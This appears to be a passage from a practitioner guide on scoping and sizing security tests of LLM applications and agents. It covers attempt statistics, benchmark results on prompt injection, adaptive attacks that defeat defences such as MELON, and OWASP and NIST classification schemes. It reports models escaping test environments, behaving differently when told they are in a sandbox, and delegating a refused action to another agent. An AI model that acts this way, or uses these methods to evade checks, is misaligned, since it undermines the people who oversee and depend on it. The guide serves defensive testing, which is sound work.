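Testers may also need a stand-in for the web. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Risky Bulletin, Risky Business' newsletter, 2026) discusses cases in which AI models escaped their test environments, and notes that expert organisations took days to notice. The test network should block everything except the approved addresses, because instructing the agent to stay within the test is not enough. The testers should check this by trying to reach a forbidden address themselves before they give the agent any task.

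This safety makes the tests somewhat less realistic. In *Pwn the Enterprise* and the Comet attacks, the agent used real logged-in services, with their redirects, error messages and login checks. A copy of Gmail may lack a behaviour that the attack depends on, or a protection that would have stopped it. The security firm Forcepoint protected real users by testing hidden instructions in emails with synthetic data and a throwaway Microsoft account system. But ReversingLabs points out that the email summariser in that experiment had no guardrails, so the results don't show how a protected product would perform.

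The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Zenity's researchers exploited this when they got Atlas to message every real WhatsApp contact, partly by telling it that it was in a sandboxed test with fake users. In a commissioned test, obviously invented names or a balance of exactly $1,000,000 might likewise make the agent seem more reckless than it would be with real customers. It could also become more careful if it thought its security was being tested. Before relying on the results, the testers can check whether the agent behaves differently when the test data is more convincing.

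Testers can make the test more realistic without harming real people by opening ordinary accounts with the actual email and shopping services, filling them with invented data, and letting the agent send messages only between those accounts. They can also prove access with a harmless action, as Hacktron did by proposing a change to OpenAI's code instead of reading through the code. To test payments, the client might approve one small purchase from its own test shop, with a spending limit at the bank in case the agent tries to buy more.

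## How many attempts a test needs and how strong the attacker must be

A server with correct access checks refuses the same forbidden request every time, but a language model's answers vary because its words are usually picked partly at random. In TicketOracle, a planted concert review made Llama 3.3 fetch an administrative page in six out of ten attempts, so a tester who tried the attack only once could easily have missed the vulnerability.

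A single successful attempt proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how often it works, and a single failed attempt proves very little. Testers therefore have to decide how many attempts to make and how skilled an attacker to imitate.

### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all *k* of them fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

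chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1% and the attacker makes *k* = 100 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker can spread the attempts across many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of one email, containing a hidden instruction, sent to a thousand inboxes. If the instruction works on 0.1% of the assistants that read it, the attacker again has a 63% chance of at least one victim.

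Real attempts are only roughly independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a test in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, summarised text containing a planted tool call. The paper estimates that an attacker who varies the prompt has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Resending the same prompt lowers that chance to 93.6%, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. A tester with 100 runs will usually learn more from trying ten wordings ten times each than from trying one wording 100 times.

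### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a tester attacks an assistant in many scenarios. In half of them each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and in the other half the attack cannot work, perhaps because the application's code blocks the action. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario do not succeed 63% of the time:

0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.43.

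Without knowing which scenarios are weak, an attacker will succeed 43% of the time with 100 attempts, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. This doesn't make the assistant safer than the average suggests, because an attacker who targets the scenarios they know are weak will succeed 87% of the time with the same 100 attempts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had carried the same 4.7% risk per attempt, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

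In July 2026 Anthropic published a clearer example, from tests of Claude Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attack tool made by Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when the model was writing code and 0.54% when the model was operating a computer through its screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, but the computer-use successes all came from one scenario out of 14. Since 0.54% of the 2,800 computer-use attempts is about 15, the attack worked in about 15 of the 200 attempts at that scenario, or 7.5%. The average would therefore greatly understate the risk to a firm whose product resembled that scenario.

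A test report should therefore give the number of attempts and successes for each scenario, and not only a total.

### What a clean result proves

If all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, the tester looks for the rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

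*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula, and its last column gives the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once if the true rate equaled the bound.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of success in 100 attempts at that rate |
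|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 carried out none of the 40 direct attacks on TicketOracle. Even if those attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still have been 7%.

The bound holds only for attempts drawn from the same mix of attacks as the test, each made in a fresh conversation with nothing left in memory. If all 300 prompts came from an old public list, the result provides almost no evidence about how the application will handle a prompt that someone writes tomorrow, and more runs of a weak attack would not change that.

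### New attacks on a model that resisted the old ones

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, measured how much a better attack changes test results. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, an open-source framework developed at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task reads text that directs it to do something harmful.

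The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest of AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had set aside, so its success wasn't limited to the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

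The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor. A firm that reran an old test suite after the upgrade would have seen a real improvement but would not have known how exposed its agent still was.

CAISI also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each. If every task had carried the same 57% risk, success within 25 attempts would have been practically certain, so some tasks were clearly harder to achieve than others. The potential harm varied too. One task was to send a harmless email, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both likely to work and very damaging. CAISI warns that a low success rate is not a reason to dismiss the theft of a large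 amount of data, so a tester should list each task's success rate next to the harm the task would cause.

### Attacks adapted to twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. The paper argued that those developers had mostly tested with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

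An adaptive attack works in a loop. A program or a person writes several candidate texts, sends them to the protected system, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In different versions of this loop, the researchers had a language model rewrite promising texts, trained a model to write attacks, and adjusted individual tokens using calculations from inside the target model. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

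The 12 defences fall into four groups:

| Kind of defence | Example | Result of an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for stock attacks |
| Further training of the model | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for stock attacks |
| A separate model that filters text | PIGuard | 71%, the lowest among the four filters; the others exceeded 90% |
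| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the check, 95% with it |

MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, they probably came from planted text rather than the user. Once the attackers knew this, they added a condition to the planted text so that the model would ignore the harmful part when writing a summary. Knowing how the defence worked raised their success rate from 76% to 95% in this case, which is a reason for a client to tell testers how its defences work.

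The results can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power and, when attacking filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who attacks an assistant by email gets no such score and may never learn whether the attack worked. The percentages therefore show what a determined attacker with good feedback can achieve, not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

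### Nearly two thousand attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the largest of the three experiments, a public competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They could type instructions directly or plant them in content that the agent read, and they saw the agent's response immediately. An automated judge assessed the attacks first, and human experts reviewed appeals.

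The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper's main figure is 12.7% because it counts user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. A buyer comparing two products needs to check that both products' success rates count the same thing. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The participants got every model to break every type of rule at least once.

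Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per type of violation, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules. With ten attempts, most models broke nearly all of the rules. Those attempts used attacks that had already worked on some model, so the ten-attempt result represents an attacker with a good library of attacks rather than a beginner who is guessing.

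Many attacks also worked on models they weren't written for. In a later competition with 13 models, more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts, every model again failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. A tester building a library of attacks should therefore develop them against the most resistant model available, even if the client uses a cheaper one.

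The agents in the 2025 competition used simulated tools and had none of the approval steps or access checks that a careful firm would add around the model. The competition therefore tested whether attackers could prompt a model to attempt a forbidden action, but not whether a well-built application would have carried it out.

### The figures in 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack since then, at least with known attacks. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 indirect attacks in 37 scenarios:

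| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these comparisons with its rivals' products, although Gray Swan ran the tests.

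The card leaves out models that participants had attacked in the competitions behind the benchmark, because attacks tailored to those models would have made the comparison unfair. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it means the table shows how well existing attacks transfer to a new model, whereas the 81% in CAISI's experiment came from attacks written for the model being tested.

Changing the attacks can also change a model's score. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun running the tests with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

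How an agent works affects an attacker's chance of success as much as which model it uses, so a result from a coding test doesn't apply to a browser agent. For Fable 5.1, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0% when it called tools. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

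Safeguards around the model vary widely in how much they help. In one of Anthropic's earlier browser tests, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the attacks without safeguards, 7.6% with an old set and 1.4% with an improved set. In the July tests, professional attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. They succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios without safeguards and in none when the product screened incoming content and blocked dangerous actions. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be broken within ten attempts.

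### Scanners, people and adaptive search

A scanner that sends stock attack prompts is cheap and can cover every input route and user role overnight. It is also the best tool for checking whether an old flaw has returned, because it repeats the same prompts exactly. But unlike a human tester, it doesn't change its approach when a refusal reveals something useful about the model.

In a study of database chatbots by Pedro and colleagues, human testers did far better than an automated tool against GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues found a smaller gap with stronger automation. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors 100%. But the human figure combines the results of a large group, so it doesn't show that one hired tester would beat the program. Adding a second tester with a different approach may be more useful than doubling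 the first tester's time.

Adaptive search is somewhere between the two. The program writes new attacks for the client's own application and can run for days, but it needs a score that measures how close it is to its goal. It works well if the goal is a particular tool call, because the log shows whether the call was made, but poorly if the harm is a misleading answer that only a person would recognise. Some methods also need many queries. The best-known one, GCG, makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a string of 20 tokens.

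Automated judges also make errors. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of harmless runs, 300 runs will produce about three false alarms, which is enough to hide the difference between a safe system and a slightly unsafe one. A search program may also find attacks that fool the judge instead of the application, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. A tester can usually do the same, because successes are few, but should also read a sample of the attacks reported as failed.

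For most applications, it makes sense to start with a scanner, then have a person test the promising leads and the functions that could do the most harm. Adaptive search is most useful where the client relies on a filter or the model's own training to stop an attack.

### The argument for simple attacks

Microsoft's AI red team offers a different view of how strong an attacker a test should imitate. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from more than 80 operations, including that testers don't need advanced mathematics to break an AI system. They quote a study by Apruzzese and colleagues: "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer".

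That study looked at 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector. Their creators used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same in their own work. One image-reading model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the request on a picture. In another operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Each step was fairly simple, but the team had to understand the whole system to connect them.

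They also recommend starting from the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards, and leaving out attacks that the model isn't capable of falling for. For example, a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, won't follow instructions written in it. They add that automation helps testers cover more ground, people are still crucial, and the work of securing these systems will never be complete.

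Nasr and colleagues also consider the mathematical methods unreliable and recommend working directly with text. Many of their successful attacks were a few sentences of plain English that presented the harmful action as a required step, but finding them took many rounds of feedback, so stock prompts alone are not enough. The two papers agree that a tester should adapt, and they differ mainly on how much effort real attackers will make.

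How strong the attacker in a test must be depends on the target. An attacker who wants any victim can send one simple attack to thousands of assistants and ignore the failures, while one who wants a particular bank's customer records has a reason to study that bank's assistant for weeks. The evidence from phishing pages and from products tested up to October 2024 may also be out of date, because simple attacks were enough when most models were easy to steer. A stock attack is now much less likely to succeed against Fable 5.1, so a tester will probably have to work harder to learn anything about an application built on it.

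The attacker's opportunities also matter. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. *LaCache* (2026), a study of systems that store and reuse model answers, makes a similar point about an attack that succeeds about 0.4% of the time. An attacker would need roughly 164 attempts for an even chance of success, and ordinary monitoring would probably notice that many. A client can rely on this only if its monitoring works, so testers should make their attempts at a realistic pace and check whether anyone raises an alarm.

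### When to stop

The client and the testers should agree on stopping rules before testing starts, because it is tempting to stop as soon as the results look good. The rules depend on what is being tested.

For a control outside the model, such as a gateway that checks the user's login, testers can stop once the control has refused every forbidden call for each function and role, including the planned variants. Repeating the same call 300 times would add little.

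Testers can report an attack as soon as it causes harm that the client cannot accept. They need to run it more times only if the client wants to compare two fixes or decide which flaw to repair first.

The difficult case is an attack that depends on the model and hasn't worked yet. Suppose a shop's assistant can issue refunds after reading customers' emails. The shop thinks that it would notice an attacker after 20 emails, and it will accept a 5% chance that one of the 20 succeeds. Each email can then have a success rate of at most about 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.25%. The rule of three gives the number of clean attempts needed:

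3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200.

A script can make 1,200 attempts at one function, but testing 12 pairs of functions would take 14,400. It may then be cheaper for the shop to require a person to approve refunds, and the testers can check that requirement with a few direct calls.

If an attempt succeeds, the testers can't discard the result and start a new series in the hope that every attempt fails. One success in 300 attempts raises the upper bound on the attack's success rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. After fixing the flaw, they can start a new count, which should include variants of the attack as well as the original.

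A minimum number of attempts isn't enough on its own, since 1,200 poor attacks are easy to make. The client can also require that someone who knows how the defences work spend an agreed time trying to trigger each of the most harmful actions, and that an adaptive search continue until it stops finding better attacks. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues argue, a test without a successful attack doesn't prove that a defence is secure. A useful report would record that two testers with access to the system prompt made 1,200 attempts in March without success, and would not describe the assistant as secure.

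### What should trigger a retest

A result applies to the application as it was on the day of the test. Four kinds of change should lead to new tests:

| Change | What may be different | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model may resist old attacks but follow new ones | The whole attack library, with the same number of attempts, and some new attacks written for this model |
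| New system prompt | A reworded rule may leave a gap or weaken another rule | Every scenario in which the client relies on the prompt |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | The model can do more harm, alone or by combining tools | Direct calls to the tool, and every pair of tools it belongs to |
| New data source | Strangers may have another way to plant text | The route from the source to the model, then planted instructions sent along it |

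A newer model is not always harder to attack. In Anthropic's July coding tests, Shade broke Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios and the earlier Sonnet 5 in 7. With only 40 scenarios, chance may explain part of the difference, but that is no reason to skip the retest. Firms that use a provider's model should also find out whether the provider can replace it without notice. If the provider offers a fixed version, the firm can choose when to switch and test the new version first. Otherwise, it can run a small set of attacks every night and investigate if the success rate rises sharply.

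Attacks can improve while the application stays the same, as happened after the audit of Comet. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan's indirect injection competition had six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026. An attack library from the first round would be missing several months of new techniques. A firm whose agent can move money or read private records should therefore schedule its next test even if it plans no changes to the application, and should replace part of the library each time.

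## How published guides and testing services sort applications

The number of attempts matters only for the parts of an application that are in scope. A firm buying its first test may take that scope from a published guide or from a testing company's order form, and these sort applications in different ways. OWASP alone has several documents on the subject, written by different project teams. One classifies an assistant that searches documents as a simple system, while another has a chapter of requirements for the database behind the search.

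### Sorting whole applications

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) is for firms choosing a testing company or tool, and it divides applications into two classes. Chatbots and retrieval systems are simple. Agents that call tools, MCP systems and groups of cooperating agents are advanced. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that most applications in large firms are still simple, and describes what a buyer should expect for each class:

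| | Simple | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers can do | Attack through long conversations and false personas, attack the retrieval, and repeat their attempts | Tamper with tool calls, poison memory, send harmful messages between agents, and get a user's agent to call an administrator's tools |
| What they measure | Success rate of jailbreaks, how often attacks get past the guardrails, how often the model invents facts, and the severity of leaks | Rate of unsafe tool calls, how much possible misuse of MCP tools the test covered, and how often one agent contaminates another |

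This split helps a buyer rule out unsuitable sellers quickly. A company that examines only the model's answers can't properly test an agent, because an agent may report a refusal after it has changed a record. Help Net Security also lists warning signs, including stock jailbreak prompts passed off as original work and promises of complete coverage. A good seller has a person verify severe findings and keeps the logs needed to replay a multi-step attack.

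The German testing firm usd objects that two classes are too few. usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) points out that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger actions. A chatbot that triggers actions arguably belongs in OWASP's advanced class already, so that part of the objection is mostly about careless labelling. The point about data is stronger, because a leak from a simple chatbot that discusses patients' test results would do far more harm than a leak from an equally simple one that discusses laptops. usd also considers the criteria's focus on AI too narrow because the website and login system around the model need testing too, as they did at McHire. It further complains that the criteria give automated tools too much prominence, but it has an interest in saying so because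 it sells tests by human experts.

NIST plans to separate assistants from agents by how independently they act. It is developing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The five planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. A firm that already uses the catalogue could extend its existing checks.

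NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent system as one that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. A shop's AI assistant that looks up one order at a customer's request hardly fits that description. But it still calls a function, and it may reveal other customers' addresses if nothing checks who owns the order. A firm that used the agent label to decide what to test could fail to test for this. The separate category for groups of agents is useful because an agent that refuses an action may still ask another agent to do it, as Atlas did with Amazon's shopping assistant.

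The overlays are behind schedule. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists a concept paper and an annotated outline but no public draft. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that assesses loan requests, so it offers little help with an LLM application. The title is new because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents still call the project COSAiS.

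#### What one testing company asks

HackerOne describes its own service in *H1 LLM Application Pentest*, which shows what one seller asks before calculating the hours but isn't independent evidence that the tests work. The company offers an add-on that extends an ordinary application test to features that supplement a product, such as a chat window or a summary button. It also offers a standalone test for products built around AI, including agents and applications with large-scale retrieval.

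The add-on covers prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, output handling, system prompt leakage, misinformation and unbounded consumption. The standalone test covers these and six more subjects, including excessive agency, the supply chain, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

How central AI is to a product is a poor guide to the product's risk. A summary button may be a minor feature of an email program, but it puts strangers' text into the same prompt as private messages. The add-on would test that button for prompt injection but doesn't list excessive agency as a subject, so a buyer would have to ask whether the testers will check what else the model can do. One advantage of the add-on is that it comes with a conventional application test, which a buyer of the standalone version should arrange separately.

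HackerOne's scoping questions are more informative than the choice between two versions. HackerOne asks how many AI functions and agents the application has, whether it uses retrieval, whether the public can reach it, how its behaviour differs between user roles, and which model, filters and rate limits it uses. The published list omits the question of who can write the text that the model reads, which is what made ForcedLeak possible. It also omits whose login the functions use, a question that would expose the flaw in Include Security's token-reset bot. A buyer can volunteer both answers. HackerOne doesn't publish a formula for turning answers into hours, so a buyer can't use the list to check a quotation.

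### Sorting the tests instead

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, published in November 2025, groups its 32 tests by the part of the system they examine: 14 cover the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. This grouping makes it easier to assign each test to people who understand that part and can fix it.

A firm that rents its model can also use the list to rule out tests, but it has to go through them one by one rather than drop a whole group. The test for poisoned training sets is in the model group, while the tests for poisoned fine-tuning and for theft of a model during development are in the infrastructure group. Dropping the model group would therefore leave some tests the firm can't use. It would also remove the test of whether the model keeps to its intended goal, which matters for an agent even when someone else trained the model.

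An attack that involves several parts of an application is harder to fit into this scheme. For ForcedLeak, the guide puts the tests for indirect prompt injection and for limits on an agent's behaviour in the application group, but the test for runtime exfiltration in the data group. If a different team handled each group, every team could finish its list without anyone submitting a lead, asking the agent about it and watching where the data went. A firm using the guide should add tests of a few complete attacks and make one person responsible for each.

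OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four phases. The examples in the right-hand column are tests from the earlier cases, placed where they fit best:

| Phase | What the testers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model alone, including its bias and its resistance to jailbreaks | Run the same attacks against two models |
| Implementation | Guardrails, retrieval, access control and tools | Query the index with two users' credentials |
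| System | Suppliers, sandboxes and the components around the model | Check which files and networks a program in the sandbox can reach |
| Runtime | People and agents working together | Measure whether approval fatigue makes employees accept a harmful request |

Examining a flaw in more than one phase can lead to two defences. The guide cites images that leak data through their web addresses, the method EchoLeak used. A developer can control what the model writes and separately clean the addresses before a browser requests them. If either control fails, the other may still stop the leak.

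The phases are less reliable for deciding what to test next. OWASP suggests focusing infrastructure tests on the weaknesses that looked most serious when testers examined the model. This would have been a mistake with TicketOracle, because its function was unsafe even with models that refused every direct attack. The guide also recommends running some system tests independently of the model, which is the better rule for any control in the application's code.

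The phases also overlap. Rate limits appear on the checklists for implementation, system and runtime. If a client hires different companies for different phases, each may leave testing them to another, so the contract should name the company responsible.

OWASP sensibly recommends that a firm with many applications start by testing those that are critical to the business or handle sensitive data. It adds that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. That can be true when the attacker has to type into the chat window, but in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, outsiders attacked assistants that only employees could use.

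### Depth as a level

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* comes closest to treating scope and depth separately. Version 1.0, the latest stable one, contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Some chapters apply to particular architectures, including one on memory and vector databases, one on agents and one on MCP. Each requirement also has a level from 1 to 3:

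| Level | Kind of control | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | Every AI application, including low-risk internal tools |
| 2 | Standard protection for sensitive data or important decisions | Systems in live use, especially those that serve customers or process personal data |
| 3 | Protection against sophisticated attackers | Critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other valuable targets |

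A firm can choose the chapters by architecture and the level by how much is at stake. A hospital chatbot without tools might need few chapters but a high level. An agent that tidies public product descriptions on a test site might need more chapters but only level 1. Two chatbots with the same design can therefore have different levels, which addresses usd's complaint about sensitive data.

The standard includes no method for assessing risk, so the firm has to judge it for itself. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* suggests rating each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. Autonomy depends partly on the design, but data sensitivity and potential impact can differ between applications with the same design.

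A higher level requires more demanding controls, but not necessarily more thorough testing. One requirement is to verify that an agent's login credentials change on a defined schedule, which a tester can do by inspecting the schedule and the records of past changes. Inspecting records can't establish resistance to prompt injection, and a buyer can't tell from "level 2" whether the testers made ten attempts or 1,200. The contract therefore has to state the level, the number of attempts, the time available and what the testers know beforehand.

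OWASP warns in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* that black-box testing doesn't suit every application. If an application is deeply embedded in a firm's business processes, it may be more useful to give the testers some inside knowledge or to assume that an attacker has already broken in. OWASP also calls for repeated attempts and gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 tries. However, 15 failed attempts aren't enough to clear an application, because even if the attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 18%.

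A list of what the testers will do is more useful to buyers judging depth than the number of tests, because guides and services count different units. The *AI Testing Guide* has 32 tests, HackerOne advertises 89 test cases, and the AISVS has 191 requirements. HackerOne says each of its checks contains 8–15 validation points, whereas the *AI Testing Guide* has a single entry for indirect prompt injection, which could take a week to test properly. The *AI Testing Guide* also includes tests for bias, invented facts and explainability, which a client may not think of as security.

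If the contract cites the AISVS, it should include the version number with each requirement, such as v1.0-C9.4.3 for the one on agents' credentials. OWASP is already preparing version 1.01 and warns that the identifiers may change.

### Where retrieval belongs

The documents disagree most clearly about assistants that search a store of documents:

| Source | Where it places retrieval |
|---|---|
| OWASP's vendor criteria | In the simple class, with chatbots |
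| *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* | In the implementation phase, with guardrails and tools |
| AISVS | In a chapter on memory, embeddings and vector databases |
| HackerOne | In the standalone test, with agents, if the application has a vector store or large-scale retrieval |
| OWASP AI Exchange | In a separate procedure with five layers |

There is a reasonable case for grouping retrieval with chatbots. An assistant that only searches and answers can't delete a record or send a payment, so testers have far fewer combinations of actions to consider than with an agent. OWASP's simple class also takes retrieval into account, since Help Net Security lists attacks on retrieval among the skills a vendor needs for that class.

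OWASP AI Exchange, however, calls retrieval "a second input channel with its own authorization surface". It keeps retrieval tests separate even when the assistant also has tools, because testing tool calls doesn't cover planted documents or which documents each user is allowed to read. For an assistant with tools, testers also have to check whether a planted document can lead to a tool call.

The grouping matters most when testers decide what counts as a failure. If the search returns a file that the user isn't allowed to read but the model leaves it out of the answer, the jailbreak rate is zero and the testers record no leak. Under the AI Exchange's rule, the same result is a failure. Help Net Security mentions one extra measurement for retrieval systems, how reliably the search works under attack, but this may not include checking permissions.

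The vendor criteria are meant for judging sellers, and a seller in any class can be good at testing retrieval. But testing retrieval takes different skills from jailbreaking chatbots, and a company that is excellent at jailbreaking may have nobody who can inspect an index. OWASP AI Exchange calls for a team that understands search engineering as well as attacks. According to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, the attacks on Microsoft Copilot that researchers presented in 2024 mostly exploited weak search permissions, not flaws in the model.

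Treating every retrieval system as complex would waste money. If an assistant searches only public help pages that a few trusted employees can edit, its searches can't expose secrets and outsiders can't plant text in the pages. It is reasonable to test such a system much like a chatbot once the testers have confirmed both facts. If outsiders can add or edit documents, the test needs planted documents, even if everything in the index is public. The test also needs direct queries from each kind of account if users have different reading rights, even when no outsider can write to the index. A buyer who tells the testing company which of these conditions apply will get a more suitable quotation than one who asks for a test of a "simple" system.

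## One assistant scoped at four stages of its growth

When a developer adds a feature to an assistant, the firm can estimate how much more testing it needs by listing where text enters, where the model's output goes, and who uses the assistant. A class such as "simple" or "advanced" isn't enough to estimate this. For example, Larkfield, an invented garden furniture retailer, starts with a plain chatbot and gradually turns it into an agent.

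An entry point here is a place where someone can put text that the model will read. An outlet is anything that receives the model's output, including a system that carries out a function call. The role is the kind of user whose session the model is running in. Then

combinations = entry points × outlets × roles.

The counts below illustrate growth and are not industry figures.

Brauchler, a technical director at NCC Group, recommends a similar grid in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025). It lists the sources of a model's input along one side and the consumers of its output along the other. Each cell describes what an attacker could achieve by that route. His sample grid has 12 cells, and he marks five of them "N/A". Larkfield's version adds roles because a planted instruction can do more damage in an employee's session than in a customer's.

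### From four combinations to 84

#### The plain chatbot

The only entry point is the chat box. The outlets are the chat window and a transcript that Larkfield emails to the customer afterwards. The roles are customers and support staff, who use the same chatbot to find answers. That makes 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, but only three can occur because Larkfield doesn't email transcripts of staff chats.

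#### With document retrieval

The assistant now also searches Larkfield's own documents, some of which are only for staff, and product reviews, which any customer can write. With three entry points, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Removing the three that involve emailed transcripts for staff leaves nine.

#### With two account functions

One function looks up an order, and the other changes the order's delivery address. Order records contain notes typed by buyers and delivery drivers, so the records become the fourth entry point. The two functions are new outlets because the model writes their arguments. The total is 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

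Staff change addresses in a separate console, so the gateway refuses any address change that the assistant requests in a staff session. This rules out four combinations, and the missing staff transcripts rule out another four, leaving 24.

#### An agent with outside connectors

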